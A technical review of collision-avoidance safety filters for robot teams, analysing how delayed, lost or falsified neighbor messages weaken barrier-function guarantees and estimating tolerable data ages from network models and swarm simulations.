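# Multi-robot collision-avoidance shields under delayed, lossy or falsified neighbor information

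## What a collision-avoidance shield needs to know about other robots

A collision-avoidance shield, also called a safety filter, is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller, or nominal policy, may be a trained neural network or a few lines of hand-written code that steer toward a goal. It outputs an action many times a second, and the shield changes any action that could lead to a collision and passes on the rest. Engineers can often prove that a robot with a shield stays safe even when they can't prove anything about its controller.

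In a warehouse fleet or a drone swarm, many of the obstacles are other robots with their own controllers and shields. A robot can sometimes observe its neighbors (the robots close enough to matter for collision avoidance) with its own sensors, but it often depends on radio messages, which can arrive late, get lost or carry wrong positions. Book and Bradley (2026) observe in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* that work on safe coordination typically assumes continuous and perfect sharing of states, which robots with limited resources cannot provide. The effect of imperfect neighbor data depends on where the shield uses them in its calculation.

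### Two robots on crossing paths

Two round robots, each 80 cm across, are driving on a flat floor. Robot 1 is at (0, 0) and drives east at 1 m/s. Robot 2 is at (1, −1) and drives north at the same speed, so both will reach (1, 0) in one second. Their shield must keep their centers at least D = 1 m apart. The robots touch when their centers are 0.8 m apart, so this leaves a margin of 20 cm.

Many shields for such robots use a barrier function, a function of the robots' states that is non-negative while they are safe. For robots at positions p₁ and p₂ a common choice is

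h = |p₁ − p₂|² − D²

which is zero when the robots are exactly D apart. The shield limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the designer picks. While the robots are far apart, h is large and they may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach. Under this rule, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−γt), which is never negative if h(0) ≥ 0, so robots that start in the safe set (the states with h ≥ 0) remain there. The safety proofs establish this property, which control engineers call forward invariance.

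If the robots accept velocity commands u₁ and u₂, then dh/dt equals 2(p₁ − p₂)·(u₁ − u₂), and the rule becomes a linear inequality in the commands. The shield takes the velocities û₁ and û₂ that the nominal policies propose and looks for the closest pair that satisfies the inequality:

minimize |u₁ − û₁|² + |u₂ − û₂|² subject to 2(p₁ − p₂)·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ −γh

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that small computers solve in milliseconds. If the proposals already satisfy the inequality, the shield leaves them unchanged.

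In the example, with γ = 1 per second, h is 2 − 1 = 1 m² and may fall by at most 1 m² per second. The proposed velocities, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would make it fall by 4 m² per second. The program removes the excess of 3 by adjusting the velocities to push the robots apart along the line between them, and returns (0.625, 0.375) for robot 1 and (0.375, 0.625) for robot 2. Both robots slow to about 0.73 m/s and turn away from each other. The shield repeats the calculation with new positions at the next time step.

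*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes a testbed at the Georgia Institute of Technology that runs this program, with added constraints for walls and speed limits, to protect its robots from code that outside users upload. A webcam above the arena tracks the robots, and one server solves the program for the whole team more than 30 times a second. In one trial, ten robots swapped places under this protection. A companion paper, *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016), adds that zero velocity always satisfies the inequality, so stopping is always allowed. User code also runs on the local server, which makes latency negligible. The Robotarium's guarantee therefore depends on neighbor data that is nearly current and comes from the same camera image for every constraint.

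Robots with more momentum cannot stop at once, and for them the barrier has to account for braking. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(|p₁ − p₂| − D)) − (closing speed)

where a₁ and a₂ are the robots' acceleration limits. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair, both braking fully, can still stop its approach at distance D. The commands are now accelerations, and the permitted rate of fall is γh³ instead of γh. Wang and colleagues call the full set of these pairwise constraints safety barrier certificates.

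### Where neighbor data enter the calculation

The shield uses the neighbor's position in two ways. First, the position determines h, which sets how fast the robots may approach each other. If the data place robot 2 only 20 cm too far away along the line between the robots, h rises from 1 to 1.6, and the shield lets the robots approach each other at 0.50 m/s instead of 0.35 m/s, about 40% too fast. Second, the position determines the direction p₁ − p₂ in which the shield pushes. A sideways error barely changes h but rotates this direction, so part of the avoidance effort no longer separates the robots.

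Velocity matters most for robots that need time to brake, because the closing speed is part of their barrier. Their acceleration limits matter too. In the hardware trial by Wang and colleagues, small Khepera robots could accelerate at 2.0 m/s² and a larger Magellan robot at 0.5 m/s². When a Khepera and the Magellan are 10 cm from the separation limit D, they may close at up to 0.71 m/s. A shield that assumed the Magellan could brake as hard as a Khepera would allow 0.89 m/s, and the pair would then need 16 cm to stop. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair stays safe if neither robot overestimates the other's acceleration limit. In their method, each robot starts by assuming the lowest limit in the team and raises its estimate as it observes stronger accelerations.

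A robot's type can change which constraints apply. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, simulated a warehouse with people who ignore the robots. A shield written for a fixed list of robot types violated its safety distances in 89–100% of episodes with unlisted types. Their own shield, which derives a new type's constraints from a formal description, still violated its safety distances in 20–70% of episodes, each time after constraints that could be satisfied individually came into conflict.

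The shield also needs position data to decide which robots to consider. Checking every pair in a large team is slow. On the Robotarium's server, the joint program took 78 ms per step for 100 robots, compared with 5.4 ms per robot when each considered only its neighbors. Wang and colleagues use a robot's own limits, together with the lowest acceleration limit and highest speed among the other robots, to derive a radius beyond which it can safely ignore them. For the agile robots in their simulation, with speeds up to 0.6 m/s and γ set to 1, this radius is about 2.1 m larger than D. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, narrow the list further by activating a constraint only if the neighbor is within a critical radius and the pair's predicted closest approach, assuming constant velocity, is small enough. The prediction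 requires the neighbor's velocity as well as its position, and if the test wrongly excludes a neighbor, the shield applies no constraint for it.

### Sharing the effort

The Robotarium's server chooses the velocities of both robots in a pair. Robots in the field usually compute their own velocities, so the other robot's action is also unknown. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, point out that with a single barrier function h for the whole team, every robot would need the current states of all the others to compute h, and also their current actions to compute dh/dt. They add that this may be infeasible in practice.

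The usual solution is to split the inequality between the robots. In the example, h may fall by at most 1 m² per second, so each robot limits its own contribution to 0.5 m² per second. Robot 1 enforces 2(p₁ − p₂)·u₁ ≥ −γh/2, which does not contain u₂, and robot 2 enforces the same inequality with the indices swapped. The two inequalities sum to the joint one, and in this example they also produce the same velocities as the joint program.

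*Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) shows that making each robot fully responsible for avoiding a collision fails when each checks only its own action. Each robot then uses the whole permitted decrease in h, so together they decrease h by twice the permitted amount. In the paper's simulation, two robots crossing paths collided this way when each robot's check classed accelerating as safe, although both ran the same rule and received new positions every 50 ms.

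Splitting the avoidance effort equally fixes this only if the other robot does its half. Jankovic and Santillo simulated three robots, with one standing still in the middle while the others passed it from opposite sides. The middle robot's optimization program had no solution, so the robot braked, which had no effect because it was already stationary. The other two kept doing only their halves and collided with it. As one remedy, Jankovic and Santillo examine a predictor-corrector controller, which compares the neighbor's expected acceleration with its actual acceleration and compensates for the difference. Earlier work had shown that this works for two robots even if one does not cooperate, with an error that shrinks with the time step. However, the controller needs more neighbor data, because it must also know the other robot's acceleration.

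Two robots need not share the work of avoiding each other equally. Wang and colleagues divide it in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, which gives a Khepera 80% of the responsibility toward the Magellan and the Magellan 20%. Wu and colleagues still use this rule in 2026. When avoiding a person, their robot takes full responsibility for meeting the constraint and subtracts the person's possible acceleration from its own braking power. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recompute the shares at each step from how strongly each robot can accelerate away from the other and toward its own goal. In simulations with 30 robots of five kinds, this lowered the proportion of steps in which a robot's optimization problem had no solution from 3.48% with equal shares to 1.92%.

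Refined shares, however, require more agreement between robots. The theorem of Kim and colleagues holds if all robots enforce their shares at the same time, the shares of each pair add up to one, and every robot's program stays solvable, which crowding can prevent. To compute such a share, a robot needs the neighbor's heading, speed, type of drive and intended velocity. If one robot computes a share of 0.5 for itself and the other computes 0.3, a fifth of the required effort is missing and neither program reports an error. Autenrieb and Spiller let the two robots bid for responsibility, so one of them may enforce the constraint alone. At least one robot of every active pair must be responsible, which again requires the two robots to have consistent lists.

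*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) proves a separation guarantee that depends on neighboring drones having matching data. Each drone computes the midpoint between itself and a neighbor and stays at least a set distance back from it on its own side. Because both drones use the same midpoint, they stay at least twice that distance apart, less their motion errors. If one drone's data place the other 20 cm too far away, its midpoint shifts by 10 cm and the guaranteed gap shrinks by the same amount.

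Wang and colleagues prove that two robots with different values of γ stay safe, because the sum of their constraints behaves like one constraint with a weighted average of the two values. The proof assumes that both robots use the same relative position and velocity, so it does not cover robots that disagree about those.

A designer can avoid relying on a neighbor's cooperation by guarding against every action the neighbor could take. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes this as safe even against adversaries but often needlessly conservative. Kim and colleagues tested one such shield. With 10 robots, about a third reached their goals. With 30 robots, only 1% did, compared with 89.6% under their own method, which shares responsibility between robots. The worst-case shield violated the safety distance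 less often at that size, 1.4 times per trial compared with 5.1, largely because its robots often froze. Most designs accept dependence on neighbors because sharing responsibility keeps dense teams moving.

### Shields on grids

Other shields use a finite number of states, such as the cells of a grid map, instead of distances and speeds, and permit or block whole actions. The rules come from a safety automaton, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines as a finite set of states, a starting state, a subset of safe states, a list of possible inputs and a table of transitions in which no path leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one. The shield blocks actions that could lead out of the safe subset. It therefore needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, a requirement that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*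 (2017) calls the main downside of the method. With several robots, the state includes every robot's cell, so the shield needs neighbor data and the number of states grows rapidly. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), one central shield could not be built for more than two robots on the grid maps tested. Factored shields, each of which guards one part of the map, scaled better and, with one of the learning methods, allowed no collisions in the four grid examples. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reviews dynamic shields, which reduce communication by merging when robots come near each other. Some discrete shields need no messages, but *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they block some safe coordinated actions.

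### Delay, loss and false reports

A robot's data about its neighbors can be wrong or missing because of delay, loss or false reports. A delayed message arrives some time after the state it describes, and a lost message never arrives. A false report gives the wrong state for a robot, either because the sender falsified it or because the sender was given false data.

The standard measure for delay and message loss is the age of information. If the newest message a robot has received about a neighbor describes that neighbor at time t′, the age at time t is t − t′. In Ballotta and Talak's method, each robot sends its state, its last action and a time stamp, so that the receiver can compute this age.

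The table below shows how each fault affects the crossing robots. The proof requires dh/dt to be at least −1 in total. Robot 2 has correct data in every row and contributes its half, −0.5. Only robot 1's data change.

| Robot 1's data on robot 2 | Robot 1's velocity (m/s) | Robot 1's contribution | Total dh/dt (m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.63, 0.38) | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 s old | (0.87, 0.20) | −1.33 | −1.83 |
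| None | (1, 0) | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| False, 1 m too far south | (1, 0) | −2.0 | −2.5 |

With delay, robot 1 solves its program correctly but uses old data. Half a second ago robot 2 was farther away, so the shield lets robot 1 approach too fast and pushes it in a slightly wrong direction. If both robots use data of that age, h falls at 2.65 m² per second. One such step does not cause a collision, since h is still 1 m², but it violates the inequality, which the safety proof requires to hold at the true positions at every moment. Jankovic and Santillo describe the general effect as a difference between the constraint that guarantees safety and the one that the robots' independent calculations satisfy. A wider safety margin can compensate for this difference if the difference is small enough.

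A single lost message only makes the data older until the next one arrives. A run of losses lets the age grow without limit, and the guarantee that Book and Bradley prove for intermittent communication holds only while the age stays bounded. The collision-avoidance constraint may eventually be removed altogether. In Ballotta and Talak's method, a robot discards messages beyond a maximum age, drops a neighbor from its list when none of that neighbor's messages remain, and applies no correction when the list is empty. Messages can also be lost in only one direction. In Autenrieb and Spiller's method, a robot assumes that a neighbor with a working link accelerates away as hard as the robot does, and that a neighbor without a link holds its course. With one-way loss, the robot that still receives messages may therefore expect evasive action from a neighbor that has no data about it.

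False reports are harder to handle because the error can be any size and the message can be fresh. In the last row of the table, the age of information is zero, and robot 1's program accepts the proposed action unchanged. A robot can also falsely report what it will do. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (2024) studies robots that negotiate how much each will contribute to its neighbors' safety, and analyzes how far a robot's neighbors can collectively fall short of their commitments before the robot can no longer keep itself safe. If robot 2 reports the false position and also ignores its half of the effort, h falls at 4 m² per second, the same rate as with no shield.

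## Describing the network: how old and how incomplete neighbor data get

In the crossing example, robot 1 approached robot 2 too fast using data half a second old. To judge whether a shield will work with a given radio, its designer needs to know how often the data get that old. This requires a distribution of data ages for each link (one direction between two robots). The distribution depends on how the robots take turns on the channel, which messages are lost and how the receiving software handles gaps.

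### Taking turns on one channel

The simplest channel to describe is one with time slots. Each of N robots broadcasts its state in its own slot, so the others hear it once per frame of N slots. The age of its data rises steadily between broadcasts and drops at each one, in a sawtooth. It drops to one slot length instead of zero, because a packet describes the state at the start of its slot and takes the whole slot to send (*Status Updates Over Unreliable Multiaccess Channels*, 2017). With 20 robots and 5 ms slots, the frame lasts 100 ms and the age varies between 5 and 105 ms. With 100 robots the frame lasts half a second, as in a drone swarm that Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*. If a broadcast fails, the next chance comes a full frame later, so each lost message adds more to the age in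 a larger team.

Time slots require a schedule and a common clock, and Wi-Fi normally has neither. A Wi-Fi sender listens, waits a random time and transmits if the channel is quiet. This works well for a few robots, but waiting times and packet collisions increase with the number of senders in range. Robots that crowd together at a doorway may therefore get older data when they are close enough to collide. Ballotta and Talak model this with a delay that grows with the number of nearby robots.

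Tripathi, Kadota and colleagues (2022), in *WiSwarm*, measured the effect with small computers that sent video frames to a central one in a campus building. With 14 senders at 50 frames a second each, the average age under ordinary Wi-Fi was almost 50 times as high as under their scheme, in which the central computer polls one sender at a time. Much of the difference came from queues. Ordinary Wi-Fi sends the oldest frame first, so a congested sender uses its air time on outdated frames, while their scheme keeps only the newest. When they tuned the frame rate to the number of senders, the ratio fell to 2.2. In flight tests with tuned rates, the average age on ordinary Wi-Fi was 0.10 s for one drone and 0.19 s for two, and with three almost nothing got through. Their scheme served five drones with an average age of 0.16 s.

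Each of these frames took 25 kB in the flight tests, while a message with a time stamp, position and orientation took 45 bytes. A team that sends only states will congest its channel much later, but by the same mechanism, so raising the broadcast rate to get fresher data can have the opposite effect.

Cheap radios and relays make neighbor data older. *Avoiding collisions at any (low) cost* (2020) describes drones that broadcast their positions with a single Wi-Fi chip. A drone misses messages while its chip is sending, and it can receive at most half of what the others transmit. If messages must pass from robot to robot, each relay holds them until its next broadcast. *DCP and VarDis* (2024) calculates that five such hops at 10 broadcasts a second take 0.25 s on average if the broadcasts are almost regular, and 0.5 s if their timing is completely random.

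Outdoor measurements can be much worse than these figures. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones that broadcast twice a second over low-power mesh radios. Messages took 0.3–0.6 s on average, the slowest took 2.77 s, and only about 60% arrived. Even if the losses were independent, the average age of neighbor data on such a link would be about 1 s. The drones' onboard computers could have checked messages from almost 4,000 drones per cycle, so the radio limits team size long before the processor does. For very large swarms, Phillips and colleagues recommend broadcasting in time slots.

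### Runs of lost messages

Take 20 robots that each broadcast 10 times a second, and suppose that each receiver misses each message with probability 0.2, independently of all the others. The team has 20 × 19 = 380 links, which together carry 3,800 messages a second. A run of at least five losses begins when five lost messages follow a received one. Somewhere in the team, this happens

3,800 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.97

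times a second. If the last received message describes time 0, the messages sent at 0.1 to 0.5 s fail and the next one arrives at 0.6 s. The age therefore reaches 0.6 s, plus the radio's own delay. *EH from V2X Communications* (2024) counts in the same way: the age reaches x slots after at least x − 1 slots in a row without a success.

Under their nominal policies, the two robots in the crossing example would come 85 cm closer in 0.6 s, which exceeds their 20 cm margin. Most of the runs affect pairs too far apart to collide. If each robot has four neighbors close enough to matter, 80 links are relevant, and a run of five begins on one of them about every five seconds.

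Average latency does not reveal these runs. If every message that arrives takes 5 ms, the average latency is 5 ms whether the channel loses 2% or 60% of messages, because a lost message has no latency to include in the average. Average age does include the gaps. For a broadcast period T and a loss probability q it is

T(1 + q) / (2(1 − q))

plus the latency. In the example this gives 75 ms, only 25 ms more than without loss. Even the 95th percentile of age is just 0.19 s. Long runs are rare on any one link, but the team has hundreds of links and each carries ten messages a second.

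Real radios also tend to lose messages in bursts, for example while a metal shelf blocks the signal or another transmitter is active. The usual description is the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which a link switches between a good and a bad state. In its simplest form, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. If the link turns bad with probability p per message and recovers with probability r, the average loss L and the average burst length B are

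L = p / (p + r) and B = 1 / r

as *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) sets out. To imitate a measured link, a designer solves these for r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L).

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated robots under independent and bursty message loss with the same average loss rates. They gave each directed link its own two-state process. At 20% loss, a good link stays good for the next message with probability 0.96, and a bad link stays bad with probability 0.84. The table applies these values to the team of 20 and leaves out the radio's own delay.

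| | Independent loss | Bursty loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 20% | 20% |
| Average run of losses | 1.25 messages | 6.25 messages |
| Average age | 0.075 s | 0.175 s |
| 95th percentile of age | 0.19 s | 0.90 s |
| Share of time a link's age exceeds 0.5 s | 0.03% | 10% |
| Runs of 5 or more in the team (age reaches 0.6 s) | 1 per second | 60 per second |
| Runs of 10 or more in the team (age reaches 1.1 s) | 1 in 54 minutes | 25 per second |

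When losses come in bursts, the average age of neighbor data roughly doubles, and runs of ten lost messages go from about one an hour to 25 a second. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) found in simulation that bursts also weaken a common remedy, sending every message twice, because both copies tend to fall into the same burst.

Engineers who test a shield on a network emulator should count the losses and the runs of consecutive losses it produces, because the average loss can differ from the configured rate. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* reports on an emulator that used the configured loss rate as p, the probability of entering the loss state. With p set to 1% and a recovery probability of 35%, the average loss was 2.78%. Earlier versions of the test profiles set only p, which made the losses independent.

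Guarantees such as Book and Bradley's need a firm limit on age, which neither random model provides. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), on vehicle platoons, also uses a fixed pattern in which exactly ℓ messages fail after each success and the receiver keeps the last value. The age then never exceeds ℓ + 1 periods plus latency. On a real channel, such a limit holds only with some probability. With ℓ = 10, ages in the team of 20 would exceed it about every four and a half hours under independent loss and 21 times a second under bursty loss.

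### Retransmission can make data older

Most communication software offers reliable, ordered delivery. The sender keeps each message until the receiver confirms it, retransmitting it if it is lost, and the receiving software passes messages to the application in their original order. This suits files and commands, but it can harm a shield, which has no use for an old position once a newer one has arrived. Suppose a robot broadcasts every 0.1 s, the message sent at 0 s is lost, and its replacement arrives at 0.4 s. The messages from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 s arrive on time, but the software holds them until the replacement arrives, an effect called head-of-line blocking. Meanwhile the shield works with the message from −0.1 s, whose age reaches 0.5 s. Under best-effort delivery, which never retransmits, the shield would have received the 0.1 s message on time, when the message it was using was only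 0.2 s old.

*Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) models this delay for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, and checks the model on two computers joined by a cable, with packets dropped at set rates. In ROS 2 the sender periodically sends a heartbeat, a short message that lists what the receiver should have. The sender retransmits a lost message only if both the heartbeat and the receiver's reply get through. For small messages sent 10 times a second with 20% loss and a heartbeat every 100 ms, the model predicts that 67% reach the application without delay. Another 13% arrive on the first attempt but must wait for an earlier message. The average delay is 48 ms, with a standard deviation of 103 ms. With a heartbeat every 200 ms, only 53% reach the application without delay, and the average delay rises to 132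 ms.

These figures apply to the strictest settings, under which ROS 2 keeps every message until it is delivered. ROS 2 can also deliver on a best-effort basis and store only the newest message, which suits state broadcasts better because the next broadcast replaces a lost one. States should also travel separately from images and laser scans. In *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) sent large messages over Wi-Fi without retransmission. At 1% packet loss, 77% of 33 kB messages arrived but only 9% of 330 kB messages did, because one missing fragment makes the whole message unusable. A robot's state avoids this problem when sent separately because it fits into a single packet.

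Network coding lets a receiver recover lost packets without waiting for any particular one. The sender transmits combinations of packets as well as the originals. For example, it might send a, b and a + b, and a receiver that gets any two of the three can work out both a and b. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (Zaher, Solovey and Cohen, 2026) compares best-effort delivery, retransmission and adaptive network coding. In adaptive coding, the sender adds combined packets in advance to cover the expected loss and adjusts their number after feedback.

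In the first simulation, ten robots in a 200 m square improved their position estimates by exchanging measurements of one another, with a round-trip time of 0.4 s. Under best-effort delivery, the estimates worsened steadily as loss increased. Retransmission worked well at moderate loss but failed abruptly at higher loss, because packets arrived after the one-second window in which the estimator could use them. With coding, the error stayed near that of a perfect link at every tested loss rate below 100%. Even without loss, delay worsened the estimates when a robot treated late measurements as current. Inserting each measurement at its timestamp and recalculating from there removed most of the added error.

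In the second simulation, a car was overtaking a truck at 28 m/s while another car approached in the same lane at the same speed. The truck blocked the view, so the overtaking car depended on radio packets from the oncoming one. It would abort once it had received 25 packets, and a separate calculation showed that it would crash if it aborted later than 5.5 s into the run. The chance of a packet arriving rose from 10% to 90% as the cars approached each other. In 1,000 runs, the car aborted in time in about 80% with coding and about 60% with retransmission, which had a long tail of late completions.

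The overtaking car in this test counts the packets that arrive by a deadline, whereas a shield would use the newest position and speed and could begin to react after a single packet. Best-effort delivery is the obvious alternative for a shield, but Zaher and colleagues left it out of this test because it does not recover lost packets. Their evidence for coding is therefore stronger for messages that must all arrive, such as the parts of an agreed plan, than for repeated state broadcasts. Their links also did not compete for air time. On a crowded channel, the extra coded packets would make all senders wait longer.

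### What to log

Each message needs a sequence number and the time when the state it reports was true. A timestamp added at transmission leaves out the time the data spent in the sender's estimator and queue. The receiver should record both when the message arrived and when the shield first used it, because ordered delivery can cause a long delay between the two.

Any difference between the sender's and receiver's clocks causes an equal error in the calculated age. If the sender's clock is 50 ms ahead, the data appear 50 ms fresher than they are. Phillips and colleagues set their drones' clocks by GPS at the start, and Tripathi and colleagues synchronized theirs over the network every 120 s. Two clocks that drift apart by 20 parts per million differ by 2.4 ms after 120 s and by 72 ms after an hour. The log should therefore include the estimated clock error.

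A receiver can measure the gap between two received packets using only its own clock. *Virtual Traffic Lights* (2018) treats this gap as the most important measure of communication in its field tests with cars at a Pittsburgh intersection. However, the gap does not show transit time, so a link with regular gaps of 100 ms may still deliver data that are half a second old.

The shield should record the age at every control step and separately for each link. The age is lowest just after a message arrives, so recording it only on arrival would miss the peaks. Links can also differ even when the robots are the same. The eight drones of Phillips and colleagues had identical hardware and software, yet in the first series of flights two of them had worst-case delays of 0.89 and 0.97 s, while the other six stayed below 0.65 s.

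For the longest silence on each link, the log should also record the distance between the two robots and the number of other senders in range at that moment. Short trials underestimate the longest silence. In the example with independent losses, ten losses in a row occur about once every 54 minutes across the whole team, so a ten-minute test would usually miss them.

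## Finding the delay at which a shield stops preventing collisions

The delay budget is the simplest estimate of how old neighbor data can be before a shield stops preventing collisions. It is the age at which the robots' movement since the last message could have used up the safety margin. A log of data ages can't supply this limit because it only records how old the data get.

### The delay budget

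Suppose a shield keeps the centers of two robots at least d apart and the robots touch at a distance c. While the calculated separation stays at or above d, the robots can collide only if the neighbor data are wrong by more than the margin d − c. Two robots closing at speed v are v·α nearer to each other than data of age α show. Setting this error equal to the margin gives the delay budget:

α* = (d − c) / v

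The crossing robots have a margin of 0.20 m and close at 1.41 m/s, so the margin covers neighbor information up to 0.14 s old. In the team of 20 with independent message loss, the average age of 0.075 s is within this limit, but the 95th percentile of 0.19 s exceeds it.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues derive the formula for simulated drones with a margin of 0.40 m. At a closing speed of 0.8 m/s, the delay budget is 500 ms, which equals the length of a frame with one 5 ms slot for each of 100 drones. The budget falls to 100 ms at 4.0 m/s and 78 ms at 5.1 m/s.

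The delay budget therefore depends heavily on the closing speed a designer assumes. Two of these drones flying head-on at their top speed of 8 m/s would have a budget of only 25 ms, but a shield rarely lets drones meet like that. The relevant speed is that of pairs already near each other, which depends on the crowd and on the shield itself. Nobody knows it before running the system, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues treat the budget as a scaling argument, not a guarantee.

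The derivation also assumes that the shield can always maintain the calculated separation. When a new message arrives, the calculated separation drops at once to the true separation, which may already be less than d. The shield must then push the robots apart, and in a crowd there may be no room.

### Old positions and old measurements

If a robot broadcasts its absolute position on a shared map, only its movement since the message adds error, because the receiver knows its own current position. In this case, v in the formula is the sender's own speed.

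Other robots measure the distance and direction to a neighbor. The drones of Mikołajczyk and colleagues do this once per frame, when the neighbor broadcasts. The simplest way to use an old measurement is to add it to the robot's current position, but then the calculated distance stays the same until the next measurement, however fast the robot drives toward its neighbor. The movement of both robots therefore adds error. If they approach head-on at 1 m/s each, a relative measurement is off by 20 cm after 0.1 s, compared with 10 cm for an absolute position.

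A robot can remove its own part of the error by adding the old relative measurement to the position it had at the time of measurement, which requires a short record of its own movement. The correction helps with approaching neighbors but can increase the error in a convoy. If two robots travel side by side at the same velocity, the old relative measurement is still exact, and correcting it places the neighbor too far back.

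The kind of error a shield faces depends on how the receiver uses a message as well as on the message's format. Ballotta and Talak's robots broadcast absolute states, but each receiver subtracts them from its own state at the same past moment. It passes the resulting relative state to a learned predictor, which must account for both robots' movement since that moment.

### A swarm under increasing delay

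Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated 25, 50 and 100 drones that start in one part of a 43 m by 19 m arena and fly through a 2.31 m gate to a shared goal. Two drones touch when their centers are 0.30 m apart, and the shield is set to keep the centers at least 0.70 m apart. A routing layer supplies each drone's velocity from a plan computed in advance and steers the drone away from places more crowded than planned. Every 10 ms, the drone's shield corrects this velocity for up to eight nearest neighbors, using the distance barrier of the crossing example with γ = 20 per second. In each pair of drones, the one farther from the goal yields more. If no velocity satisfies all the constraints, the shield loosens the neighbor constraints equally, by the smallest amount that gives a solution.

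With slots of fixed length, a larger swarm is denser and also has older data. To separate the two effects, Mikołajczyk and colleagues varied the slot length at each swarm size, so that all three swarms flew with frames of 75 to 300 ms. They also ran a control with the usual measurement errors (standard deviations of 10 cm in distance and 2° in direction) but no delay. No drones collided in the control at any swarm size, so measurement error alone does not explain the collisions that occurred with delay.

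The table gives the share of drones that came within 0.30 m of another at any time in a run, averaged over ten runs for the 250 ms frame and thirty for the others.

| Frame | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

The longest frame without collisions was 175 ms for 25 drones and 125 ms for both 50 and 100 drones. With longer frames, collisions rose steeply. At 150 ms, half of the runs with 100 drones included a collision, compared with one run in thirty with 50 drones.

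Larger swarms reach their limit at shorter delays partly because they start more tightly packed. When the smaller swarms started with the same 1.05 m spacing as the largest, 19% of drones in swarms of 25 and 54% in swarms of 50 collided at 250 ms, more than before but still far below the largest swarm's 95%. The first contacts came within seconds, in the starting area and at the gate. With a 200 ms frame, the closing speed at these contacts rose with swarm size from 4.0 to 5.1 m/s, and drones that close faster use up the margin sooner.

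The budgets for these two speeds are 100 and 78 ms, so the drones tolerated longer frames than the formula suggests. Mikołajczyk and colleagues explain this by the sawtooth pattern of the age, which averages only half a frame. The shield also begins to slow a pair well before it reaches 0.70 m. At a calculated distance r, it permits a closing speed of

γ(r² − d²) / (2r)

which allows 4.0 m/s down to r = 0.93 m and 5.1 m/s down to r = 1.00 m. Consider a pair that reaches this distance just as both drones take a measurement. The calculated distance then stays fixed, so the drones may keep their speed until the next measurement. They touch after (0.93 − 0.30)/4.0 = 0.157 s in the first case and (1.00 − 0.30)/5.1 = 0.137 s in the second. Both times are close to the measured limits, although the calculation leaves out measurement error and the fact that the two drones measure at different moments.

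The same calculation shows that two shields with equal margins can tolerate different delays. With γ = 5 per second, the shield would begin to slow a pair closing at 4.0 m/s when they are 1.86 m apart. If the pair did not slow down, they would touch 0.39 s later. This setting also slows traffic, because the drones keep more distance from each other at every speed.

### Errors that last a whole frame

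In the main runs, the simulator drew a new measurement error at every 10 ms control step. A real receiver gets one measurement per frame, so the error stays the same until the next frame. Mikołajczyk and colleagues repeated the runs with 100 drones and one gate, this time holding each error for a full frame. The share of drones that collided was 0.2% at a frame length of 75 ms, 6.3% at 100 ms and 48% at 125 ms. In the main runs, none had collided at 125 ms.

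An error that changes every 10 ms does little harm, because a drone moves at most 8 cm before the error changes again and the errors tend to cancel out. An error held for a whole frame acts as a constant offset that uses up part of the margin. If the measured distance is 10 cm too long, 30 cm of margin remains, and the delay it can absorb at 5.1 m/s falls from 78 to 59 ms. Held errors caused no collisions without delay, even over a 500 ms frame, so the drones collided only when error and delay together used up the margin.

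With held errors, Mikołajczyk and colleagues place the limit for 100 drones between 75 and 100 ms, although a few drones already collided at 75 ms. On their channel, that limit would require slots of 0.75 to 1 ms. Designers should start from these lower figures, since real receivers hold their errors.

Real limits may be even lower. The simulated drones move in a plane and change velocity instantly, whereas a real drone uses up part of its margin while braking. The simulated channel also loses no messages. With a 100 ms frame, a single loss would raise the maximum age for that pair to 200 ms. The steep rise in collisions beyond the limit is less reliable than the limit itself, because simulated drones fly on undamaged after a collision and can hit others, while a real swarm would lose drones at the first contacts.

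### Limits found with other controllers

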